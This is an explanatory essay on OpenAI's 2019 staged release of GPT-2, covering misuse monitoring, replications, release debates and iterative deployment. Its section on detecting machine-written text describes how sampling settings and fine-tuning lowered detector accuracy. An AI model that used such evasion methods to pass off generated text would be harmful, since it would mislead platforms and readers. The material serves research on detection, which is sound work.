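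OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these discussions had declined by the mid-May release, and the participants seemed to understand little about machine learning. The company attributed much of the interest to press coverage. By November it had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but nobody writing code for either, and it concluded that the lower tiers posed a less immediate threat than it had thought.

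OpenAI acknowledged that this evidence was of little use for judging the top tier. Intelligence agencies don't discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It left tracking such groups mainly to governments and specialist companies.

Timing also limited the monitoring. Until November, the public could download only the smaller models from OpenAI, so the monitoring mostly showed how people used those. Staged release is meant to work this way, but it requires predicting how people will use a larger model from how they used a smaller one. If spammers had ignored the 774-million-parameter model because its text needed too much editing, they might still have used a larger model whose text needed less. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output of text generators became more reliable and coherent.

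### Detecting machine-written text

OpenAI also wanted to know whether a website could filter out GPT-2's writing automatically. The simplest detector, which it published in May, used the frequencies of words and word pairs. Solaiman and colleagues tested it on an equal mixture of human and machine text, where guessing would be right half the time. It correctly classified 88% of passages when the machine text came from the smallest model, but only 74% when it came from the largest.

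The same detector's accuracy depended heavily on how the user generated the text. A user can have the model pick each word from all possible next words or only from the most likely ones. Picking from the top 40 produces safe, rather predictable prose. Accuracy on the largest model rose to 93% with that setting, but a spammer who knew this would choose another.

Attackers could also use fine-tuning to evade detection. OpenAI tried to detect GPT-2's output by measuring the probability GPT-2 assigned to each passage, and this method was 83 to 85% accurate. When OpenAI fine-tuned the text generator on Amazon reviews but left the detector unchanged, accuracy fell to 76%. The Middlebury team saw a larger drop with another laboratory's detector, which missed most of the propaganda generated after fine-tuning. But that detector almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so the team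 thought that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would justify suspicion.

The best detector came in November. OpenAI built it on RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text, and it recognised the full GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy. But accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing, in some tests on text generated with different settings from the training text. Training the detector on text generated with a more varied way of choosing words solved most of this problem.

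Even 95% accuracy is too low for a large website. Suppose a site receives a million comments a day, 10,000 of them written by machines, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both human and machine comments. It would catch 9,500 machine-written comments and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. In November it recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about the accounts involved. It published its detector, knowing that this would also help people trying to evade it.

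### Replications and imitators

Staged release works only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model first. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most kept their versions private.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 model and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He estimated that he had used about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google had given him free under a programme for researchers. According to Shevlane, Jack Clark of OpenAI called Leahy and explained the potential misuses in more detail, which shifted his views but didn't quite convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the safety of very advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little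 harm but that a norm of caution was worth protecting. This persuaded Leahy to keep the model private.

Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. His *Addendum* compared it with OpenAI's on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. His model scored 43.79 on passages from Wikipedia and OpenAI's scored 18.67. On the LAMBADA test, the scores were 109.47 and 8.63. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. His decision not to release it therefore probably prevented little misuse, though he thought someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model.

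The next replication was stronger and public. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its third model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter model, described in *OpenGPT-2*. The two lead authors were master's students with no previous experience of language modelling. They estimated that a training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again supplied free. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because so many people could replicate it, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. They had tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, without success. On the usual tests, their model was slightly worse than OpenAI's largest and better than its second largest.

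OpenAI's restrictions on access had indirectly helped the Brown students. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration version of one of the smaller withheld models, with no access to the weights. The group decided to build its own system, Grover, which specialised in fake news, and published the training code in May. The students adapted that code for their replication.

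In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users specify the kind of text they wanted. Salesforce had consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, but not OpenAI's policy team.

Several other laboratories followed OpenAI's example. The Grover team held back its largest models from the public until September but sent them to researchers who asked by e-mail. Hugging Face, a company known for sharing its work openly, trained its own version of GPT-2 and announced that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a model about the size of the one OpenAI had already released, although it thought people overstated the risk of fake news. Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train such models, published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter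 model but did not release the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity.

Shevlane called the staged release a "partial success" and estimated that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2. The Brown model appeared just over six months after the February announcement. For the last two and a half months of the staged release, OpenAI was therefore withholding the full model while anyone could get a slightly weaker one.

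## Did OpenAI hold GPT-2 back because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly?

OpenAI probably did not hold GPT-2 back because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. The people who withheld the model feared misuse, and some of them also wanted practice at handling more powerful systems, including AGI, so OpenAI's 2025 account has some basis. But there is little evidence that their decision depended on believing in a sudden jump, and Brundage publicly rejected that belief on the day OpenAI announced the model.

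Brundage's own claim covers both whether a belief in sudden AGI played any role in holding GPT-2 back and whether the release foreshadowed iterative deployment. The first depends on what people at OpenAI thought in the winter of 2018–19, and the second depends more on what the company did afterwards.

### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2019

OpenAI did not mention AGI in the February announcement. It wrote about fake articles, impersonation and spam, and thought that progress in generating text, images, audio and video was making disinformation campaigns cheaper to run. Someone who expected AGI never to arrive could have had the same worries.

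OpenAI also cited its April 2018 Charter, in which it had written that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It now wrote that GPT-2 might represent "the early beginnings of such concerns, which we expect may grow over time". The Charter is about how OpenAI means to develop AGI, so AGI was certainly part of the context. But concerns that start small and grow fit gradual progress better than a sudden jump. If AI systems handle only toy problems until AGI arrives, a developer has less reason to expect the risks of publishing to grow gradually.

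OpenAI's remaining reason concerned the field's usual practice of publishing code and models along with papers. OpenAI wanted its "experiment" to start the kind of debate that biotechnology and cybersecurity researchers had held for years about work that others could misuse.

Brundage, Clark and their colleague Amanda Askell explained the decision the same day on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage said that other researchers had held results back before. He considered it new that OpenAI had done so explicitly because of misuse and had told everyone, to establish a norm for AI laboratories. Clark compared this to a manufacturer launching a lawn mower by telling the press that it leaks a little oil.

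These were the reasons OpenAI gave publicly. If it wanted ordinary researchers to take it seriously, it might have left a theory about sudden AGI out of its announcement, so what its staff said elsewhere matters too.

### What employees told Shevlane

The main independent evidence comes from Shevlane's interviews with 42 members of the AI research community, including several people at OpenAI, between 2019 and 2021. He gave his interviewees invented names. The interviewees had little reason to favour either side of a dispute that began years later, though some were describing events from a year or more earlier.

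Shevlane first looked at where the worry about malicious use came from. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that he found was in a 2016 post by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow, who offered it as an alternative to the usual fear of a superintelligent machine with its own goals. Goodfellow thought people were the more important danger. They were already using simple AI to defeat CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and would do greater harm as AI "gradually becomes more capable". So at least in Goodfellow's version, the category of risk that OpenAI cited for GPT-2 assumed gradual progress.

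In 2018 Brundage was the first author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long report written mostly by academics and OpenAI staff. It raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes withhold findings for security reasons or "merely delay" publishing them. An OpenAI employee who co-wrote the report told Shevlane that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to do something about them.

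A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that staff played with GPT-2 during 2018 and asked each other whether they had built a text version of deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos or images made with AI. Some colleagues told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Another interviewee also mentioned the political setting, saying that misinformation on Facebook was fresh in people's minds and that the model wrote fluent stories about things that had never happened.

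The worry grew as the model improved during training. Around December or January, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples to colleagues and noted how many attempts each had taken, so that they wouldn't think he had picked out the best ones. He thought this made people much more alarmed. The staff saw what the model could do and imagined somebody using it in an election. None of these recollections involves a theory of AGI.

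Cameron said that, in addition to its concerns about misuse, OpenAI wanted to withhold the model as "a symbolic thing", to see what would happen if a laboratory departed from the default of publishing everything. Robin, a member of the policy team, agreed that there was some symbolism. Cameron argued that progress was fast and would get faster, and that if researchers didn't start changing their norms while the change still looked like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important.

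Shevlane concluded that OpenAI's worry about the model, which it had no settled way of releasing, coincided with the wish of some staff to try new ways of publishing, for which they needed an occasion. This supports part of the 2025 statement, because some of the caution was for the sake of later systems and would have seemed excessive to people who judged it only by GPT-2's abilities. However, Cameron's reason for starting early was that norms change slowly while AI improves quickly. Rapid improvement can be continuous, so his reason didn't depend on AGI arriving suddenly.

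Cameron also gave a more tactical reason, which neither OpenAI nor Brundage brought up in 2025. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a similar system, Transformer-XL, and mentioned generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to release its work in the normal way, and they wanted to speak first, partly to frame the discussion.

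### Why practising for AGI does not mean expecting a jump

The clearest public statement that GPT-2 was practice for AGI came from Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. He told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that if the AI community succeeded in building AGI, it would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of AI researchers handling high-stakes work. If there were none, he said, people had to generate their own evidence, and OpenAI was doing so.

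Clark's remark makes it hard to argue that AGI had nothing to do with the decision to hold back GPT-2. It also resembles the 2025 statement, in which OpenAI wrote of "practicing for the AGI moment". On its own, the remark would fit with Clark expecting AGI to arrive suddenly and wanting as much practice as possible beforehand.

Holding GPT-2 back as a rehearsal would make equal sense for someone who expected AGI to arrive gradually. A rehearsal requires only a belief that the stakes will be higher later and that people will be slow to learn. For example, a hospital that expects slightly more emergency patients every year might hold its first large emergency exercise in a quiet month, because staff need time to learn the routine and mistakes do less harm while the wards are half empty. The exercise would be out of proportion to that month's patients, though nobody was expecting a sudden surge.

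Gradual progress makes some kinds of practice more useful. OpenAI's partners measured how convincing GPT-2's articles were, and its staff looked for spammers and negotiated terms for sharing the model. This experience is most useful if the next few systems resemble GPT-2 and pose larger versions of the same problems. If AGI arrived suddenly, a developer might keep the general habit of caution but find that most of the specific lessons no longer applied.

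Clark gave a fuller and more critical account in 2020, in another podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*. He said that OpenAI had made "a classic error". People who develop a technology see its second through fifth generations as well as the first, he said, and OpenAI had worried about what later versions of GPT-2 might do. "I think we did anchor on the future more than the present," he said.

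This is the best support from anyone involved for the charge of outsized caution, but Clark still favoured staged release. He said only that he would have done more of the research on bias and misuse before the first model came out. By his account, he had extrapolated too far from a series of models and treated the early ones as if they had the powers of the later ones. People who expect steady progress can easily make that mistake. In the same interview, he predicted that by 2025 researchers would have models that could generate short videos of specific people, and he thought these would need tighter controls than a language model.

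### Did anyone at OpenAI expect a jump?

In his 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, Brundage criticised the habit of dividing AI's problems into short-term and long-term ones, which he admitted having encouraged. He thought much of it came from overconfident views of AI as "not being a big deal until it suddenly is a huge deal". He said the evidence increasingly suggested that "we're in a more sort of gradual world".

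He was speaking on the day of the announcement, six years before OpenAI attributed the decision to the view he was rejecting, so neither faulty memory nor the later dispute can have influenced what he said. His words are strong evidence of his own reasoning but weaker evidence of his colleagues'. His wording also suggests that he thought some people still expected AGI to arrive suddenly, though he didn't say whether any of them worked at OpenAI.

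The history of OpenAI's founders offers a better case for its account. In January 2016, a few weeks after the company's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about a blog post on whether AI research should be open. Internal Tech Emails, a site that collects such correspondence, later published the email. Sutskever said the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes enormously more powerful in a very short time. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

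Sutskever added that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", though he thought that sharing everything was still right for the time being. OpenAI later quoted his words about openness to show that Musk had understood that its mission did not require it to give AGI away.

This e-mail can be connected to the decision to withhold GPT-2. In it, Sutskever discussed a sudden takeoff and accepted that OpenAI should become less open. Two years later, the company wrote in its Charter that it would probably publish less. Ten months after that, it cited the Charter when it withheld GPT-2, in an announcement that Sutskever co-wrote. The 2025 passage is easier to understand if whoever wrote it had this history in mind.

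But this argument has gaps. Sutskever was summarising another writer's scenario, and he introduced it with an "if". He himself proposed becoming less open gradually as AI got closer, which is sensible whether the final stage of development is fast or slow. OpenAI gave safety and security as its reasons in the Charter and the announcement, without mentioning a takeoff. Sutskever also described the danger of somebody using published research to build a hostile superintelligence, whereas in 2019 OpenAI worried that somebody would use a finished text generator to write spam.

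There is less evidence of what the other leaders thought. Dario Amodei also co-wrote the announcement and Brockman commented on a draft, so both presumably accepted its reasoning, but the announcement contains nothing about how they expected AGI to arrive. Altman's name does not appear among its authors or in its acknowledgments.

Staff disagreed about the release. In Weights & Biases' *Miles Brundage — Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage recalled in 2020 that there were "a bunch of different perspectives internally" and that the staff had tried to turn them into a consensus. Some put more weight on avoiding harm, and others on letting researchers check OpenAI's claims and build on its work. He thought the cautious wording of the announcements reflected this. People can agree on a decision for different reasons, and one or two of the staff may have been thinking about a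 hard takeoff. So "none of it" is safer as a description of the arguments staff made to each other than of everything they were thinking.

Brundage argued in that interview that publishing a model might be irreversible, so it made sense to gather more information first if possible. He said OpenAI had started from a default of openness but became worried when people built trial tools that wrote fake reviews and news stories. He also said the staff had expected a fairly smooth relationship between a model's size and the number of attempts it needed to produce a good text, but didn't know how convincing the best texts would be at each size. Releasing the models in stages gave them time to find out.

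AGI did affect how OpenAI handled the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Cameron told Shevlane that he and his colleagues thought a lot about "AGI dynamics". They delayed the paper by some months and deliberately made it long and dull, with many graphs and few samples of the model's writing. Shevlane inferred that they feared drawing attention to a method that others would rush to copy before anyone knew how to make AGI safe. Cameron was evidently willing to bring up AGI when it had mattered, but when he explained GPT-2, he talked about elections, fake news, publishing norms and Google. Even with GPT-3, the fear was of a race between laboratories, which could happen whether AGI arrived suddenly or gradually.

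### From staged release to iterative deployment

Brundage's claim that the release foreshadowed iterative deployment is easier to support. In their November 2019 report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues gave versions of the three purposes that OpenAI attached to iterative deployment in 2025. They wrote about using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, giving the public time to adjust to a world where written text deserves a little less trust, and spreading the benefits widely. They also expected staged release and sharing models with partners to inform decisions about later systems.

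OpenAI changed its release method with its next model, GPT-3. According to Cameron, the GPT-3 API began in early 2020 as an internal research tool, because staff learned more about a model when more of them could try it. They soon realised it might also work as a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, which Cameron said gave the company a slight incentive to make money.

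OpenAI (2020), which Brockman co-wrote, gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help to pay for OpenAI's research. The models were so large and costly to run that few organisations could have used the weights. An API would also make it easier for OpenAI to respond to misuse that it hadn't predicted.

They also explained how this fitted with what OpenAI had said about GPT-2. They wrote that malicious use had been a key concern then and was difficult to prevent once a model was public, whereas the API let OpenAI approve customers and their applications one by one. A year after GPT-2, the company still treated its old worry as sound and presented hosted access as a better way to address it. It did not suggest that the worry had come from an outdated theory of AGI.

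OpenAI also introduced the API in steps. In 2019 it had released larger and larger models to everyone, whereas it now gave the same models to more and more people, starting with a private test group that included the Middlebury Institute, one of its partners on GPT-2. It hoped to learn from this how deploying future systems would go. Shevlane called the API a natural progression from the staged release, since OpenAI was again using a temporary lead over other developers to control how people used the technology. He added that this might have been mainly a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

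| | GPT-2 in 2019 | GPT-3 through the API, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI expanded step by step | The size of the published model | The number of users and the permitted uses |
| How it looked for misuse | Public forums, research partners, its own tests | Reviews of applications and monitoring of customers |
| How it could respond | Delay the next model | Refuse or cut off a customer, or change the rules |
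| What the lessons could improve | Later release decisions | Release decisions, safeguards and later models |
| Income | None from the published models | Payments from customers |

By March 2022 OpenAI had nearly two years of deployment experience. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Brundage as first author, described OpenAI's approach as "continuous iteration". Staff assessed a model's risks before release, started with a small group of users, ran trials of new applications and reviewed incidents afterwards. According to the paper, OpenAI had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. The paper traced this work on misuse back to the 2018 report and to GPT-2.

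OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, the fear that had dominated the discussion of GPT-2. But many of the hundreds of people it stopped from misusing GPT-3 wanted something else, such as promotions for dubious medical products or role-played racist fantasies. The company had also limited the length of the texts that customers could generate, because past propaganda campaigns had involved long articles. In a trial, the limits made little difference to how often people broke the rules, and the authors came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger.

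OpenAI could hardly have learned this from GPT-2, because it couldn't see what people typed into a model they had downloaded. It also applied some of the lessons to its next models. OpenAI gave the example of toxic text in the training data, which it had not filtered very aggressively for GPT-3 but removed more thoroughly for later models.

Brundage therefore helped to write both the case for releasing GPT-2 in stages and the fullest early account of what OpenAI later called iterative deployment. He has an interest in presenting his work as consistent, but the documents support him on the main idea, which was to learn from each step before taking the next. The biggest change between 2019 and 2022 was in who controlled the model and who paid for it.

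OpenAI connected the practice to AGI more explicitly in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It said it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems, with "a tight feedback loop" of learning and adjustment, so that the world would not have only one chance to get things right. It argued that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand AI and regulate it while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI was treating gradual arrival partly as a goal, which it hoped to bring about by releasing models. In 2025 it presented gradual arrival mainly as a fact about the world that it had come to recognise.

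By 2023 OpenAI expected the first AGI to be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". It also thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be quick in its final stages. It described itself as "increasingly cautious" about building and releasing models as AGI drew nearer. So two years before the disputed statement, the company saw AGI as part of a continuum and was also growing more cautious about what lay ahead, much as Cameron and Clark had been when they explained GPT-2.

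## Was the caution out of proportion to what was known in 2019?

Holding GPT-2 back for a few months was a defensible response to what OpenAI knew in February 2019, although the company had done little to test its fears before announcing them. As far as outsiders can tell, the model later caused very little of the harm OpenAI had described. That doesn't by itself make the decision wrong, because a precaution can be reasonable given what is known at the time and still turn out to be unnecessary.

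OpenAI wrote in 2025 of caution that was outsized relative to the "apparent power" of its systems. That description can also be judged on the evidence available in early 2019, because later events can't change how powerful GPT-2 appeared then.

In 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2's samples, its test scores and a few trial tools, such as a generator of fake reviews. Clark recalled in his June 2024 essay that the models became markedly more capable as they got larger, so the staff were also thinking about the successors that somebody could build by scaling GPT-2 up. But they had not measured whether GPT-2's text would fool or defraud anyone. Clark wrote that OpenAI had warned that people could use the model to impersonate others online, but had not run an experiment to support the warning.

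In a public discussion that week, Askell and Brundage explained the caution by saying that OpenAI wasn't highly confident people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019). Hardly any developer of a general-purpose tool could be highly confident of that beforehand. The case for waiting therefore depends on what OpenAI could learn in the meantime and what other people lost because of the delay.

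### Was the danger overstated?

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published two essays on opposite sides of the question. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019) divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He thought society had to restrict the destructive kind, because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect people from it, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know what they can do. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few realised that photographs could be altered. Photoshop has done comparatively little damage, even though high-school students can use it, because everyone knows about it. Zhang expected people to become similarly sceptical of machine-written text.

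He also thought GPT-2 was too weak to be of direct use to a malicious person. OpenAI's showpiece was a news story about English-speaking unicorns, which have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang suspected that the absurd opening line helped to hide such lapses. (His essay originally linked to the wrong page of samples. After a GPT-2 researcher pointed this out, Zhang acknowledged that the unselected output was much closer in quality to the selected stories.)

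Eric Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that a propagandist doesn't need long, coherent articles. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking popular support. Fake comments in an American dispute over internet regulation had been easy to spot because they followed almost identical templates, but with GPT-2 a lobbyist could have made every comment different at very little cost. Zelikman also rejected the claim that the model was nothing special. GPT-2 improved the best perplexity on the LAMBADA test from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2.

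Zelikman also doubted that awareness would protect people from fake text as well as it had from fake pictures. Online, people mostly use pictures to reinforce what they say in words, so they can distrust a picture and keep talking. If they can't assume that a comment comes from a person, a forum has to verify its users or leave them to rely on people they already trust. Verification ends anonymity, and Zelikman thought that relying on people already trusted would formalize echo chambers.

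Zelikman probably understood better how people would misuse such a model. OpenAI's staff later came to suspect, from their experience with GPT-3, that short posts were more dangerous than long articles. Zhang was right, though, that GPT-2 was not a ready-made weapon, and the two men disagreed less in practice than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and he wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date if it believed GPT-2 was one. Zelikman would probably have favoured a fixed delay too if he had thought lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time. OpenAI never set a date, but it published the full model within nine months.

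### Was the announcement a publicity stunt?

Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that many AI researchers accused OpenAI of staging a media stunt. They had some grounds for suspicion, since OpenAI kept the full model from researchers but let selected news outlets try a demonstration version, according to Nolan. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had helped to build Grover and released it in stages. Its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's attempt to design a careful release process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The fanfare may have slightly increased the risk, since OpenAI believed that press coverage had prompted much of the early talk of misuse on the forums it watched.

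In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) defended the attention given to GPT-2. A co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, he had helped develop the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for some time, but few people listened until OpenAI showed them what a model could do. He conceded that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model. But every layperson he had spoken to about it was amazed, and he thought that showing something is possible often matters more than the engineering.

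Some specialists were also impressed. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a researcher who had interned at OpenAI in 2017 described searching a dialogue system's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context, and being shocked by the unicorn story after that experience.

OpenAI did want attention, because it hoped to start a debate about what researchers should publish. According to a retrospective on 2019 from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and new technology, many machine-learning researchers saw the announcement as deliberate hype, while reactions in policy circles were largely positive. Policy people appreciated the effort to develop norms "even if this particular work was not especially risky". In defending the decision as practice, they concede much of the critics' case that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

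### Was GPT-2 too easy to copy?

The day after the announcement, Howard estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed that 80 chips could train it in a month. Renting them from Amazon would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A more patient group could buy eight chips and finish in ten months for around $20,000. The Brown University students' later estimate matched his $50,000.

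A price like that keeps out hobbyists and small organisations but not a government. Howard thought serious misuse was most likely to come from a foreign power, which OpenAI's decision did least to stop. Zelikman conceded this too and expected a copy to appear online within a few months. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release wasn't particularly useful for work that others could replicate so easily, though it might set a useful precedent.

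Even a temporary obstacle can be useful if people prepare while it lasts. Howard compared the situation to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program is expected to help the people affected before publishing the details. An attack that exploits a flaw before anyone has had a chance to prepare is called a "zero-day" attack, and it can do enormous damage. Howard wrote that he wasn't sure he wanted "to promote a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI".

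The comparison with disclosing software flaws fits the warning better than the remedy. A software company can repair a flaw, after which the published details are mostly harmless, but no repair could stop people from being fooled by fluent text. The months of delay could allow time for better detectors, some public experience of machine-written text and perhaps new rules, but these would help only partly.

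### Did withholding the model hinder research and defence?

Zhang worried mainly about the culture of AI research. The field had moved quickly because researchers could build on each other's code and models and check surprising claims for themselves. If an influential laboratory stopped sharing, others might follow. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, said it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built applications on GPT-2, though he believed the company had acted responsibly so far.

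Others argued that secrecy made the public less safe. Vanya Cohen, one of the students behind the Brown replication, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He said language models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting text generated by the same models. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive. Howard thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify and answer it, and that this would work better if many people had them.

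Later results support Cohen only in part. OpenAI's best detector used a different language model, RoBERTa, so researchers doing ordinary detection mainly needed samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had published in May. But they needed the weights to study fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, which a determined propagandist would be more likely to use.

Zelikman proposed giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contract for specific research. OpenAI did roughly this with its four partners. An October 2019 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, credited the arrangement with reducing closed research's bias towards large institutions over small ones. But four partners were very few for a field of thousands, and other researchers who wanted to build defences had to wait or train their own model.

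These were real drawbacks, but the wait was short and OpenAI could end it at any time, whereas it could never take back a published model. Given what was known in February 2019, that is a reasonable argument for a delay of some months. It would have been a weak argument for withholding GPT-2 indefinitely, a possibility the February announcement left open. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, modestly endorsed the staged release that August, calling it "a useful experiment" that had shown how many subtle things people have to get right when deciding what to publish.

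### Did security experts thank OpenAI?

Brundage's statement that many security experts were grateful for the caution is plausible, but the public evidence for it is indirect. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had consulted security experts, defence and intelligence policymakers, and companies that disinformation campaigns might target. People in those groups could have thanked OpenAI privately. CSET also described a warm reception in policy circles, which is consistent with Brundage's statement.

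None of these sources, however, names a security expert who expressed thanks. Howard's comparison to zero-day attacks was the closest public argument, but he worked in machine learning and did not endorse the decision. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. He expected that releasing it would bring malicious use sooner and that withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

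### What "minimal evidence of misuse" can show

By November 2019 OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse", and people have since treated this as a sign that its fears were excessive. The finding supports that view only to the extent that OpenAI was likely to notice any misuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that GPT-2 is being seriously misused, and that monitoring has a 30% chance of detecting such misuse. In 100 cases, misuse occurs in 20, and the monitors catch 6 of those and miss 14. They also find nothing in the 80 cases without misuse, so they find nothing in 94 cases, 14 of which involve misuse. If the monitors find nothing, the person should therefore lower the estimate from 20% to 14/94, or about 15%. If monitoring had a 90% chance of detecting misuse, the person should lower it to about 2%.

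OpenAI was much more likely to detect amateurs on public forums than sophisticated criminals or governments. On the forums it found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no sign that the planners could carry them out. Somewhat more skilled programmers had built tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, but OpenAI judged that any fully working malicious product was still some way off.

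Withholding GPT-2 would hardly have stopped a government that could hide its work from OpenAI, because such a government could probably also afford $50,000 to train its own copy. OpenAI's inability to monitor governments therefore matters less to the release decision than it might appear. The monitoring was most informative about people who needed OpenAI to release the model, though until November it covered only their use of the smaller versions.

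### The predicted harms, five years later

In his 2024 essay, Clark returned to OpenAI's February 2019 list of malicious uses and asked whether any had happened. His answer was "Absolutely", but he said they had mostly happened with much better systems released far later, and had so far been less serious than OpenAI expected. He thought churning out low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed, was probably the most disruptive use of language models.

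He thought the staff had erred partly by imagining attackers like themselves. They asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, though few organisations had comparable skills. Misuse spread once products like ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2019, when they warned that simple interfaces could let unskilled people do harm and that the timing would be hard to predict.

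Clark also suspected that the slow release had backfired. He believed that people copied GPT-2 partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had published the model. This may be true of the Brown students, who wanted to show how easy replication was. It fits Grover less well, because that team wanted a model for studying fake news and could not get OpenAI's weights.

Control could not have lasted long in any case. Clark gave $100,000 as a cautious estimate of what it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019, and at most $500 as the cost in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, thought it could be done for about $20.

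Some evidence from 2026 fits Clark's description of the nuisance. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, recalled a period when its maintainers received "AI slop", meaning machine-written security reports that were obviously wrong or poor. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), he found these reports rather funny and wasn't worried until the quality suddenly rose. But neither his account nor Clark's essay measures fraud or political manipulation today. Clark wrote in June 2024, and models have improved so much since that his judgement about severity may no longer hold. Serious fraud with a model from 2026 would show that OpenAI had named a real danger in 2019, but not that GPT-2 was capable of it.

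Mowshowitz thought the concern looked silly only in hindsight, and he drew a different lesson from this history. He argued that AI was improving exponentially, and that people who refuse to act "too early" on such a trend and judge only by the effects they can already see will inevitably act too late.

Mowshowitz and Clark agree on the facts and differ mainly over how much harm acting early does. Clark was thinking largely of laws and licences, which governments rarely repeal, so a badly timed forecast can do lasting damage. Mowshowitz had in mind a company that waits and can later change its mind. GPT-2 was a case of a company waiting, so Clark's essay works better as a warning to lawmakers than as a criticism of the delay.

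### The comparison with Claude Mythos

The argument resumed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it considered the model too good at breaking into computer systems. It offered the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026) noted that no major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

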